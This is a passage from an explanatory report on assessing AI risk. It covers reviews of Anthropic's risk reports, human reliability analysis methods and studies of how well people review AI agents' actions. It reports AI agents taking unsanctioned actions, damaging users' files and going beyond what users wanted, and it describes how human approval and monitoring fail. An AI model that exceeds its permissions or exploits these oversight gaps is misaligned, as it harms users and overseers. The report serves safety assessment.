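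The institute saw unsanctioned actions in about one run in five, while Anthropic's first search found one incident for every 47,000 transcripts. The models, tasks and definitions of an incident all differed, so neither figure is a general rate of misconduct. An assessor who wants to multiply a rate by the number of times a company uses a model needs a rate measured on work similar to the company's.

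### What METR's reviews add

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, with varying access to the evidence. In October 2026 it published a review of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the publication process.

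Reviewers who work from a report alone can find gaps in its reasoning and unsupported claims, but they cannot check whether a monitor was running or a test environment was sealed. For METR's (2026) March review of an earlier sabotage assessment, the company shared an unredacted report and other material. Neither kind of review replaces inspecting the systems.

METR's work on a related risk shows why agreeing with a rating is different from accepting the argument for it. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development as very low. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

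Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the broad answer options and the way the questions were framed. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely, which could contribute to the same danger.

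METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the evidence in the original report alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. Some of this evidence became available only after the model's release. That later evidence supports the rating in hindsight, but it gives no reason to trust the survey the next time a company has to decide before release.

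The August report rated the risk from automated research as low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with this rating but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Both findings can be true because an early-warning threshold should take effect while the risk is still low. But a reader who saw only that METR agreed with the rating might conclude that the company had also been right about the threshold.

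Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at double the pace of progress before AI assistance. Mowshowitz reports that METR later estimated that AI was speeding up research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Because the estimate is so close to the threshold, a modest change in method could determine whether the company is judged to have crossed it, even if nobody changed their mind about the catastrophic risk.

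METR had much more access for its November work than for its October review. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it described the important redactions. It also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which outsiders cannot weigh for themselves.

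## How human error is given a probability, and how well the numbers hold

Many of the safeguards depend on a person doing a job correctly, such as reading a monitor's report or sealing a test environment. Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries have spent decades trying to predict how often people fail at such jobs, a discipline called human reliability analysis (HRA). Its main output is the human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a defined task on each attempt. If operators open the wrong valve 3 times in 1,000 attempts, the human error probability is 0.003.

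A company with good records can estimate the probability of an error by dividing the number of errors by the number of attempts. Few companies have such records, because serious errors are rare and people seldom report the ones that cause no harm. Analysts therefore usually break the task down, take a general error rate from a published table and adjust it for the conditions. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009), written for Britain's safety regulator, examined 35 methods and found 17 potentially useful for major hazards.

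### Breaking a task into steps

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, was the first widely used method. Alan Swain developed it at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, and he and Henry Guttmann published a handbook for the NRC in 1983. An analyst divides a task into small steps and looks up an error rate for each one. The analyst then adjusts the rates for conditions such as stress or badly designed equipment, and allows for the chance that somebody will notice an error and correct it. Next, the analyst arranges the steps in an event tree, a diagram that branches into success and failure at each step, and adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure to get the error probability for the whole task.

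Suppose an engineer reviewing a server change has to read the proposal, work out which machines it affects and select "reject". If the chance of an error is 0.01 at each step, and any error lets a damaging change through, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If a warning message leads the engineer to correct half of the errors at the last step, the chance of failure falls to about 2.5%.

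THERP requires a lot of work. Bell and Holroyd report that analysts can need one to two weeks of training, and that the method may be more detailed than many assessments need. Many analysts outside the nuclear industry use a quicker method.

### A worked example with HEART

Jerry Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, or HEART, in 1985 while working for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board. HEART has nine general types of task, each with a base error rate, and 38 error-producing conditions, each with a multiplier. The multiplier is the most that a condition can raise the error rate. The analyst judges what proportion of this maximum applies, from 0 to 1, and calculates the effect of each condition:

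effect = (multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1

Multiplying the base rate by all the effects gives the human error probability.

Suppose the company with the AI agent had never measured how often its first engineer misses a damaging change, and an analyst estimated the figure with HEART. The analyst treats the review as a routine, highly practised, rapid task, for which the base error rate is 0.02. The engineer is often short of time, and the multiplier for time pressure is about 11 (Bell and Williams, 2016, *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*). The engineer is also fairly new to the job, and the multiplier for inexperience is 3.

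| Condition | Multiplier | Proportion judged present | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of time | 11 | 0.4 | 10 × 0.4 + 1 = 5 |
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.2 | 2 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.4 |

The engineer's estimated miss rate is 0.02 × 5 × 1.4 = 0.14. If the company used this figure instead of 0.1 and kept its other numbers the same, it would expect 0.0014 damaging events a year, and the rating would still be low.

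Suppose a colleague puts the shortage of time at 0.8 instead of 0.4. The effect of that condition rises to 9 and the miss rate to 0.252. The company would then expect about 0.0025 damaging events a year, and the rating would be medium. The two analysts disagree only about how rushed the engineer is, and HEART provides no objective way to settle that.

Analysts may also disagree about the type of task. If the engineer works through a written checklist, an analyst might choose the category for restoring or changing a system by following procedures with some checking. That category has a base rate of 0.003. If the judgements about time and experience stayed the same, the miss rate would be 0.021, nearly seven times lower. Bell and Holroyd list the difficulty of telling task types apart as a weakness of HEART, and warn that two assessors could calculate very different probabilities for the same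 task.

They also warn of double counting, since a task description may already include some of the conditions. The calculation above may do this. The description says people do the task rapidly, so the base rate may already reflect some haste, and an engineer who is new to the job can hardly be highly practised at it.

HEART also comes with little guidance on how finely to divide a task. If an analyst treated reading the proposal and judging its effects as two tasks, each with an error probability of 0.14, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.86², or 26%, although the engineer's work would be the same as before. With enough bad conditions, the multiplication can produce a probability above 1, which analysts then reduce to 1.

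### Where the multipliers come from

Bell and Williams checked HEART's multipliers against the research literature. Of the roughly 25,000 papers they screened, only 180 had experiments that recorded errors, had at least 10 participants in each condition and used people representative of the working population.

The review left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, but not all of these had new evidence to support them, because a condition also passed if no new research challenged it. For example, Bell and Williams kept the multiplier for a conflict between short-term and long-term objectives even though nobody had studied it systematically. They made some large changes, raising the multiplier for inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3 and the one for a poor or hostile environment from 1.15 to 2. They also added a condition for distraction, with a multiplier of up to 4.

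Some multipliers rest on very little evidence. HEART slightly raises the estimated probability of error when a team has more people than the task needs. The original multiplier of 1.03 per extra person came from two studies. The reviewers found one more, in which learners were 1.29 times as likely to fail a driving test when another candidate was in the car, and they raised the multiplier to 1.2. A driving test is very different from work in a control room or a software company.

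Williams invented HEART, and his consultancy paid for part of the review, so he had an interest in the outcome. But he and Bell are open about the gaps. They argue that any remaining doubts are about the size of the effects, not whether the conditions matter or how they compare with one another. That is a reasonable defence of HEART as a guide to what makes errors more likely, but it doesn't help much with a residual risk rating, which depends on how large the effects are.

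HEART also multiplies the effects of different conditions as though they were independent. An inexperienced engineer who is short of time might do far worse than this calculation implies, or might ask for help and do better. Few experiments vary several conditions at once, though the NRC now collects results on combinations in a separate data table.

### When one person's error makes another's more likely

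HEART has no way to represent linked errors, so an analyst who used it for both of the company's engineers would have to treat their mistakes as independent. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that a second action fails after the first has failed. In the formulas, *N* is the chance that the second action would fail if the two were unrelated.

The table applies them to the company's second engineer, who misses 1 damaging change in 10 when the two engineers' errors are independent. As in the original example, there are ten damaging proposals a year, the first engineer misses 1 in 10, and the backup fails 1 time in 100.

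| Link between the engineers | Formula | Second engineer's miss rate | Damaging events per year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *N* | 0.1 | 0.001 | Low |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.00145 | Low |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.229 | 0.0023 | Medium |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.0055 | Medium |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | Medium |

A moderate link reduces the second engineer's credit from a factor of 10 to about 4.4, and a high link reduces it to about 1.8. A complete link eliminates the credit.

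The formulas are easier to understand as averages. The one for a low link can be rewritten as 1/20 + (19/20) × *N*, which means the second engineer has a 1 in 20 chance of repeating the first one's mistake and otherwise does as well as usual. The chance of repeating the mistake is 1 in 7 for a moderate link and 1 in 2 for a high link. These chances limit what training can achieve, just as shared causes limited the two AI monitors. Even if the second engineer never missed anything when working alone, with a moderate link they would still miss at least 14% of the changes that the first engineer had missed.

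The analyst still has to choose the level of dependence. SPAR-H, a later method that borrows THERP's formulas, bases the choice on whether the same people perform both actions, how close together the actions are in time, whether they happen in the same place and whether new cues appear in between. If two engineers on the same team read the same description of a change a few minutes apart, and the second can see the first's approval, that suggests a fairly strong link. If the second engineer instead runs the change on a copy of the server, the link should be weaker because the test provides new information.

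Herberger and Boring criticise THERP's dependence levels for not covering the range of possible dependence consistently. An analyst who thinks the second engineer repeats a mistake about 30% of the time has to choose between 14% and 50%. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park propose using experiments to revise the equations. Until somebody does this for the kind of work being assessed, a precise-looking figure such as 0.229 mostly reflects the analyst's choice of "moderate".

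### Later methods

SPAR-H, which the NRC commissioned for American nuclear plants, is simpler than THERP. It divides human activity into action, such as starting a pump, and diagnosis, working out what is happening and what to do about it. The base error rate is 0.001 for action and 0.01 for diagnosis. The analyst adjusts these for eight factors: available time, stress, experience and training, complexity, equipment design, procedures, fitness for duty and the way work is organised.

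SPAR-H has a better answer than HEART to the problem of probabilities above 1. If *N* is the base rate and *S* is the product of all the multipliers, the adjusted probability is

*N* × *S* / [*N* × (*S* − 1) + 1]

For a diagnosis with a base rate of 0.01 and a combined multiplier of 200, multiplying the two would give an impossible probability of 2. The formula instead multiplies the odds of failure by 200, which keeps the result below 1 and gives a probability of 0.67.

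According to Bell and Holroyd, SPAR-H's base rates were calibrated against older methods. Agreement between SPAR-H and THERP is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the two methods are not independent.

Other researchers thought that a short list of factors could not capture how accidents develop. They designed methods such as ATHEANA in the United States and MERMOS in France, in which analysts describe in detail how a crew could go wrong in a particular situation and then use expert judgement to estimate the probabilities. These methods take longer, and a reader may find it hard to trace how the analysts got from a description to a probability.

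The NRC has since developed IDHEAS to combine the strengths of earlier methods. The NRC describes the general version as a framework for building methods for particular uses. One of these methods, IDHEAS-ECA, comes with software and supports the NRC's own decisions about risk.

### The Ispra benchmark

In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, tested whether analysts using these techniques would reach the same answers. Fifteen teams from industry, regulators and research institutions took part in various stages. They studied the system that supplies water to a German nuclear plant's steam generators, and all received the same procedures, equipment descriptions and video of the control panels.

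One task was routine testing and maintenance. At first the teams analysed it in their own ways, but divided the work so differently that nobody could compare the results. The organisers then named two errors, including failing to notice a faulty valve, and told every team to use THERP and SLIM, a method in which experts weigh the conditions that affect performance. The estimates still varied widely. Finally, the organisers fixed every part of the analysis of one error except the choice of numbers. This narrowed the spread, but considerable differences remained. Teams using THERP sometimes looked in different tables and often chose different entries from the same table.

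The other task was to respond to a loss of outside power, which would leave operators about 40 minutes before the water in the steam generators fell to a critical level. Here the operators had to work out what was wrong and choose a response. The teams again differed considerably in how they divided the task and in the probabilities they calculated.

In many cases the teams' estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, even after the organisers removed differences in how the teams modelled the task. More detail did not necessarily help, since the teams that divided a task most finely tended to overlook the most important errors. The organisers had no record of how often real operators made these errors, so the benchmark showed that many estimates must have been badly wrong, but not which ones.

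### Kirwan's test against known error rates

In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested estimates of human error against known rates. They gave 30 experienced assessors descriptions of 30 tasks and two days to estimate the error probability for each. Ten assessors used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a quick method from the British nuclear industry. The assessors did not know the true rates, all but one of which came from observations of plants or simulators.

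About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate. Roughly three-quarters of the assessors gave estimates that had a statistically significant correlation with the true rates, so they could generally tell error-prone tasks from reliable ones. None of the three methods clearly outperformed the others. The assessors were poor judges of their own accuracy, and were overconfident about as often as underconfident.

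This is the best evidence for the older methods, and it shows that their estimates are much better than guesses. But more than a quarter of the estimates were off by more than a factor of ten, and even being within a factor of ten is often not enough for a rating. If an analyst estimated the first engineer's miss rate at 0.1, this test would count the estimate as accurate if the true rate were anywhere from 0.01 to 1. Across that range, the company would expect between 0.0001 and 0.01 damaging events a year, so the rating could be comfortably low or well into medium.

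Kirwan's tasks were also relatively favourable, because most involved maintenance or following familiar rules, and none required people to reason through a situation their training did not cover. A reviewer looking for an unusual flaw in a model's work may have to do that.

### Nuclear crews in a simulator

Researchers ran a harder test in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, compares how 14 licensed crews performed there with predictions from 14 analyses, which 13 teams produced using various methods. The crews did not know what accidents they would face. The staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions, and reviewers assessed the predictions before learning how the crews had done.

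The researchers used two kinds of accident, each in an easy and a difficult version, and defined 15 ways a crew could fail. In one accident, a tube broke inside a steam generator, and the crew had to identify the damaged generator and isolate it. Every crew succeeded in the easy version. In the difficult version, the instruments that would normally show radiation from the leak had failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not complete the task. Failure was defined the same way in both versions, so an analyst who looked up a single error rate for "identify and isolate the damaged generator" would have been badly wrong about at least one of them.

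Analysts' estimates for the same failure varied greatly, even though the organisers had given them very detailed descriptions. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* describes the spread of the calculated and experimental results as "close to three digits", or nearly a factor of a thousand. Some analysts gave low failure probabilities to the hardest tasks, where crews had failed. In many cases the estimates put the tasks in the wrong order of difficulty. Some analysts recognised that one task was much harder than another but gave them failure probabilities less than a factor of ten apart.

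No method was consistently cautious or optimistic. Regulators often use a simple method to set aside minor problems before studying the rest in detail, because they assume it will overestimate the risk. On these results, choosing a method with a reputation for caution does not guarantee a safe upper limit.

The experiment also tested THERP's treatment of linked errors. In the other kind of accident, the steam generators lost their water supply, and the crew had to start an emergency way of cooling the reactor before the generators ran dry. Some crews missed this deadline, but all of them started the cooling in time to prevent damage to the reactor core. Most analysts followed the usual practice and assumed that missing the first deadline would make a crew more likely to miss the second.

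The analysts had focused on what stayed the same, such as the crew and the procedure, and had paid too little attention to the new information that arrived as the accident developed. NRC concludes that every method needs a much better treatment of dependence. The result does not justify assuming that the company's two engineers make independent errors. An empty steam generator strongly signals to a crew that something is wrong, but a second engineer who reads the same description of a change may get no new information.

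The Norwegian experiment could not fully separate the effect of a method from the skill of the people using it, because few methods had more than one team. The NRC therefore sponsored a smaller follow-up at an American plant's simulator, which Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) describe in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*. The follow-up aimed partly to find out whether different analysts would get the same results from one method, and how analysts could collect information by visiting the plant. *Model, Method, and Data Issues* says the quality of an analysis depends largely on the analyst's knowledge and experience because clear guidance is lacking. An assessor given a human error probability should therefore ask who produced it as well as which method they used.

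### Why the estimates disagree

Human error probabilities are hard to check partly because researchers have recorded too few errors. If all 14 crews in an experiment complete a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and no laboratory can hire crews for that many simulated accidents. Experiments can therefore show that an estimate is far too low for a difficult task, but they can rarely confirm a very small probability for an easy one.

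Records from real work contain more attempts but are also incomplete. In a test of HEART on flying tasks such as landing and hovering, a researcher had to adjust the US Army's accident records because people usually do not report errors that cause no incident. HEART's estimates came within a factor of ten of the adjusted rates, but that result depends partly on the adjustment.

Another reason is that small differences in the situation can matter more than the type of task. No crews failed in one version of the broken-tube accident, but half failed in the other, where a few instruments had also failed. Crews also differed in how they communicated, how urgently they acted and how willing they were to go beyond the written procedure. Most methods assume a typical crew, but a company with only two reviewers depends on those two people, who may be much better or worse than average.

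The methods also handle slips better than mistakes of diagnosis. A slip is an error in carrying out the right plan, such as pressing the wrong button. In a mistake of diagnosis, the person misunderstands the situation and may then carry out the wrong plan perfectly. A general table is more useful for slips because they are more alike across workplaces, whereas a mistake of diagnosis depends on what the person sees, expects and believes at the time.

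In the difficult version of the water-loss accident, two of the three gauges showing the water level in the steam generators had failed. Some crews monitored the displayed trends but were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply that they did not analyse them, and they did not work out the real levels before the generators ran dry. Analysts often assumed that a crew that had chosen the right procedure would just follow it, so they missed the decisions crews kept making while doing so. NRC found that neglecting this thinking led to estimates of error probability that were too low.

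Methods based on a list of factors did better with carrying out tasks, while those based on detailed accounts did better with diagnosis and decisions. The accounts often described quite accurately how crews would get into difficulty. But analysts who wrote better accounts did not necessarily produce better probabilities, because they had no reliable way to turn an account into a number. Reviewing an AI agent's proposal is mainly diagnosis, so the numbers are weakest for this kind of work.

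### What defenders claim for the methods

Defenders of human reliability analysis reply that comparing tasks is often more useful than knowing the exact probability of error, because it shows which tasks are most likely to go wrong and what would improve them. In the HEART calculation, giving the engineer enough time would cut the miss rate fivefold, from 0.14 to 0.028, while removing the engineer's inexperience would cut it only to 0.1. If the two cost about the same, the company should therefore give the engineer more time before paying for more training, and this advice would hold even if the base rate were wrong by a factor of ten.

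The advice still depends on how the analyst judges the conditions. If the analyst rated the shortage of time at 0.1 and the inexperience at 0.8, their effects would be 2 and 2.6, and training would come first. Comparisons are more robust than absolute numbers, but the same disagreements can still affect them.

The evidence on ranking is mixed too. Kirwan's assessors generally ranked tasks quite well, while many of the analysts in the Norwegian study did not. In an earlier experiment, Bernhard Zimolong had 48 people run a simulated factory under 12 sets of conditions. They failed to service a machine in time on 2.9% of occasions. SLIM estimated 3.7% overall and THERP 1.6% or 2.4%, depending on the multiplier, so both were close. But when judges ranked the 12 conditions by difficulty, the correlation with the actual order was only 0.38. The judges had no expertise in the methods, so trained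 analysts might have done better. Even so, a method can estimate the average error rate fairly well while its users misjudge where the errors will happen.

The case for using the methods to find weak points is stronger. Analysts who described in detail how a crew might fail often anticipated the problems crews had, and plant managers can act on such a description by changing a display, a procedure or the training. NRC concludes that human reliability analysis can predict how crews perform but needs important improvements. It recommends combining the detailed accounts with a more structured way of calculating probabilities. It also recommends that analysts check whether their final numbers reflect the differences in difficulty they described. Many analysts in the study had apparently not done this.

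Better data should help as well. The NRC has organised the research behind IDHEAS into 27 tables, including ones on dependence, recovery from errors and situations in which a high percentage of people fail. An analyst can use the last of these to recognise a dangerous situation without claiming a precise probability for it. Simulator experiments can also replace some of the judgements in older methods with measurements, as Yang and Park propose for THERP's formulas.

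These improvements will help most where the work resembles the experiments. Nuclear crews train for years, follow detailed emergency procedures and practise in simulators that closely match their own control rooms. An engineer who approves changes proposed by an AI agent usually has none of this. Researchers have rarely tried to check whether error rates from nuclear plants hold in other industries, so an analyst who applies one of those rates to the engineer is assuming that it does.

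## People as a safeguard: how well humans review AI

Researchers can plant errors in an AI system's work and count how many the reviewers catch, rather than borrowing an error rate from a nuclear plant. The results vary widely. In one experiment, paid testers stopped fewer than 1 in 7 dangerous commands, while people reviewing machine-written medical notes have removed most of the serious errors. How much credit human review should get therefore depends on what the reviewer does and under what conditions.

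### The steps of a review

To stop an error, a reviewer must look at the output, notice that something is wrong, understand why it matters, have the time and authority to step in, and then do so. In the server example, the first engineer catches 90% of damaging changes. If the five steps are equally reliable, each must succeed about 98% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). An engineer who opened only 80% of the proposals but did everything else perfectly would miss 20% of the damaging ones, enough to raise the company's rating from low to medium.

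People often stop reviewing an AI's actions because there are too many to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking permission. Some had switched off the permission prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

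In 31 of the reports, the prompt gave users too little information to make a decision because it showed a command but not what the command would do to their files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Reading such a prompt more carefully doesn't help. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they show how review fails but not how often.

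Reviewers can also put in effort and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects, while researchers tracked their gaze, actions and physiological signals. Participants who missed defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some had the evidence but misread it. An assessor therefore can't rely on reviewers' opinion of how well they check, or on records showing that they opened the file.

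A reviewer may notice a problem but lack the authority to stop it. For example, a junior engineer may spot a damaging change but need a manager's permission to block it, or may write a warning in a comment box while the change goes ahead automatically.

### Approving an agent's commands

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

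The approval rate does not show how many dangerous commands users miss. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous, and a user rejects 300. A careful user might reject all 10 dangerous commands and 290 harmless but unwanted ones, while a careless user might reject 300 harmless commands and approve all 10 dangerous ones. Both would approve 97% of prompts. The rise from 93% to 97% may have happened because users became less careful or because Claude proposed fewer bad commands.

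Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude asks them to approve, so they do not approve everything by reflex. But people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety.

Anthropic ran an experiment to measure how often people miss dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

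A safeguard that fails 86.4% of the time reduces risk by a factor of about 1.16, compared with a factor of 10 for the first engineer in the server example.

Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to allow each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands and let 116 through. The testers had rejected 6 of those 116, but would have rejected about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Adding the testers' review to the classifier would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. An assessor who credits human review on top of an automated check needs to know how often people catch the errors that the check misses, which may be far less often than their overall catch rate suggests.

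The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a mistake, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that auto mode was safer. Its evidence from real use also favours auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

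Auto mode did worse on harder cases. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That may be good advice for a careful engineer with plenty of time, but the experiment did not measure how well such an engineer would review them.

Reviewers did better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who approved an agent's actions one by one allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. People who had first written their own permission policy approved 67% of the overreaching actions that the policy referred to them. This comparison was exploratory, and the second group saw only the actions their policies referred, so it does not show that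 writing a policy makes people careless. Reviewers doing broadly similar work missed about 40% of overreaching actions in this experiment and 86% in the earlier one, so an assessor who uses either figure needs to explain why it fits the case.

Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder reports, from Anthropic's usage data, that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. A summary of the same data on jc-aiwiki puts the share above 40% for people who have used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. They may be replacing step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in when necessary. Whether that is safer depends on how closely they watch, which the approval rate doesn't measure because these sessions produce no prompts to approve.

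### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag. In the server example, an engineer might approve a bad change because the agent recommends it, or read a change less carefully because an AI monitor has raised no alarm.

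*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for errors of commission. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
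|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestions were wrong, so a trial with a system that made no mistakes would have shown almost nothing about who was a good reviewer. In the main part of the test, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and the groups' percentages might be quite different for a product that rarely erred.

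An assessor also cannot use people's accuracy when working alone to estimate how well they review AI output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved diagnostic decisions, but incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. The same review reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to check.

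Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. A company that lets engineers approve an AI's change with one click but makes them fill in a form to reject it should therefore expect them to approve more of the AI's mistakes.

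Some experiments may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Many participants in the nine studies were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, with good reason to finish quickly. The four studies that found no bias all tested experts on work that matched their jobs, and other studies of such experts found only weak evidence of it. The radiologists show that expertise does not always prevent the bias, but an assessor should still give more weight to a test on a company's own reviewers than to one on people recruited online.

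### Reviewing clinical notes

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. ACSQHC (2025), Australia's commission for health care safety, warns that clinicians are susceptible to automation bias when they accept these drafts as accurate and complete. Its guidance also requires clinicians to review every draft. The main safeguard is therefore review by the same people the commission considers susceptible to bias, and an assessor cannot tell from the requirement how many errors they will catch.

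*From authoring to editing* observes that clinician review works as a safeguard only if clinicians are good at reviewing and actually do it, and that the published evidence on AI scribes establishes neither. Most studies look instead at how much time the tools save and how they affect clinicians' workload.

Asking clinicians to report errors doesn't show how many they miss, because they can report only the errors they notice. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them for invented, omitted or wrongly included material. The pilot also recorded how much of each note physicians edited, but a lightly edited note may have been a good draft or a bad one that nobody read. To measure how many errors physicians missed, someone else would have to compare the signed notes with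 recordings of the consultations.

There is also evidence that review can work well. According to *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is about an eightfold reduction, close to the credit given to the first engineer. But wrong words in a transcript often look odd, while an AI scribe can leave out a symptom and still produce a fluent note. *For the record* reports that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

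Careful editing also takes time. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes on each draft, which would be 90 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. An assessor who credits this kind of review should check that the clinic's schedule allows for it.

Specialists can also be effective at supervising a model. In a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care* tested AMIE, a medical language model. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented content) in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified the hallucinations, and the combination of model and cardiologist produced fewer errors overall. The trial is good evidence for that combination, but weaker evidence about how many hallucinations reviewers miss, because the 6.5% again depends on what the cardiologists recognised.

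### Adding a second person

In the server example, the second engineer gets as much credit as the first, a further factor of 10. Hospitals have relied on the same idea for decades by having two nurses check a medicine before one gives it to a patient.

Researchers in a Sydney children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required two nurses to check 3,563 of these doses independently, without telling each other what to expect. Two nurses completed the check for more than 90% of them, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In almost all the others, one nurse told the other something that could influence the result.

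These "primed" checks had no measurable benefit. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, and found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, concludes that such checks tend to confirm the first nurse's expectations.

The study was not a randomised trial, and its margin of error is compatible with a modest benefit. It also included too few independent checks to establish whether they work. Where policy let nurses choose whether to double-check, double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for other doses. Nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure, which would make the second check more useful. Even so, the error rate was lower by a factor of only about 1.3, well short of 10.

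A small randomised simulation gave a more favourable result. Among pairs of nurses told to double-check, 7 of 21 detected planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs told to single-check. Double-checking seems to have helped, but two-thirds of the pairs told to do it still missed the errors. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking leads to fewer medication errors than single-checking.

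Nurses had practical reasons for taking shortcuts. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observations and interviews on children's wards, calls the second check "performative at best". Staff lacked the time and colleagues to do it properly, and some thought it pointless for familiar medicines. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In the simulation reported in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, health workers typically identified or avoided six of eight planted hazards but completed only one of the seven double-check items.

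*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and look at the first nurse's check only afterwards. The company could similarly hide the first engineer's approval from the second. But if both engineers read the agent's own summary of a change, the agent has primed them both, so at least one of them should start from the original request and the change itself. Without evidence that this happens, an assessor has little reason to multiply the two miss rates, and the formulas for linked failures in the previous section are a better starting point.

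### Why a better system can have worse reviewers

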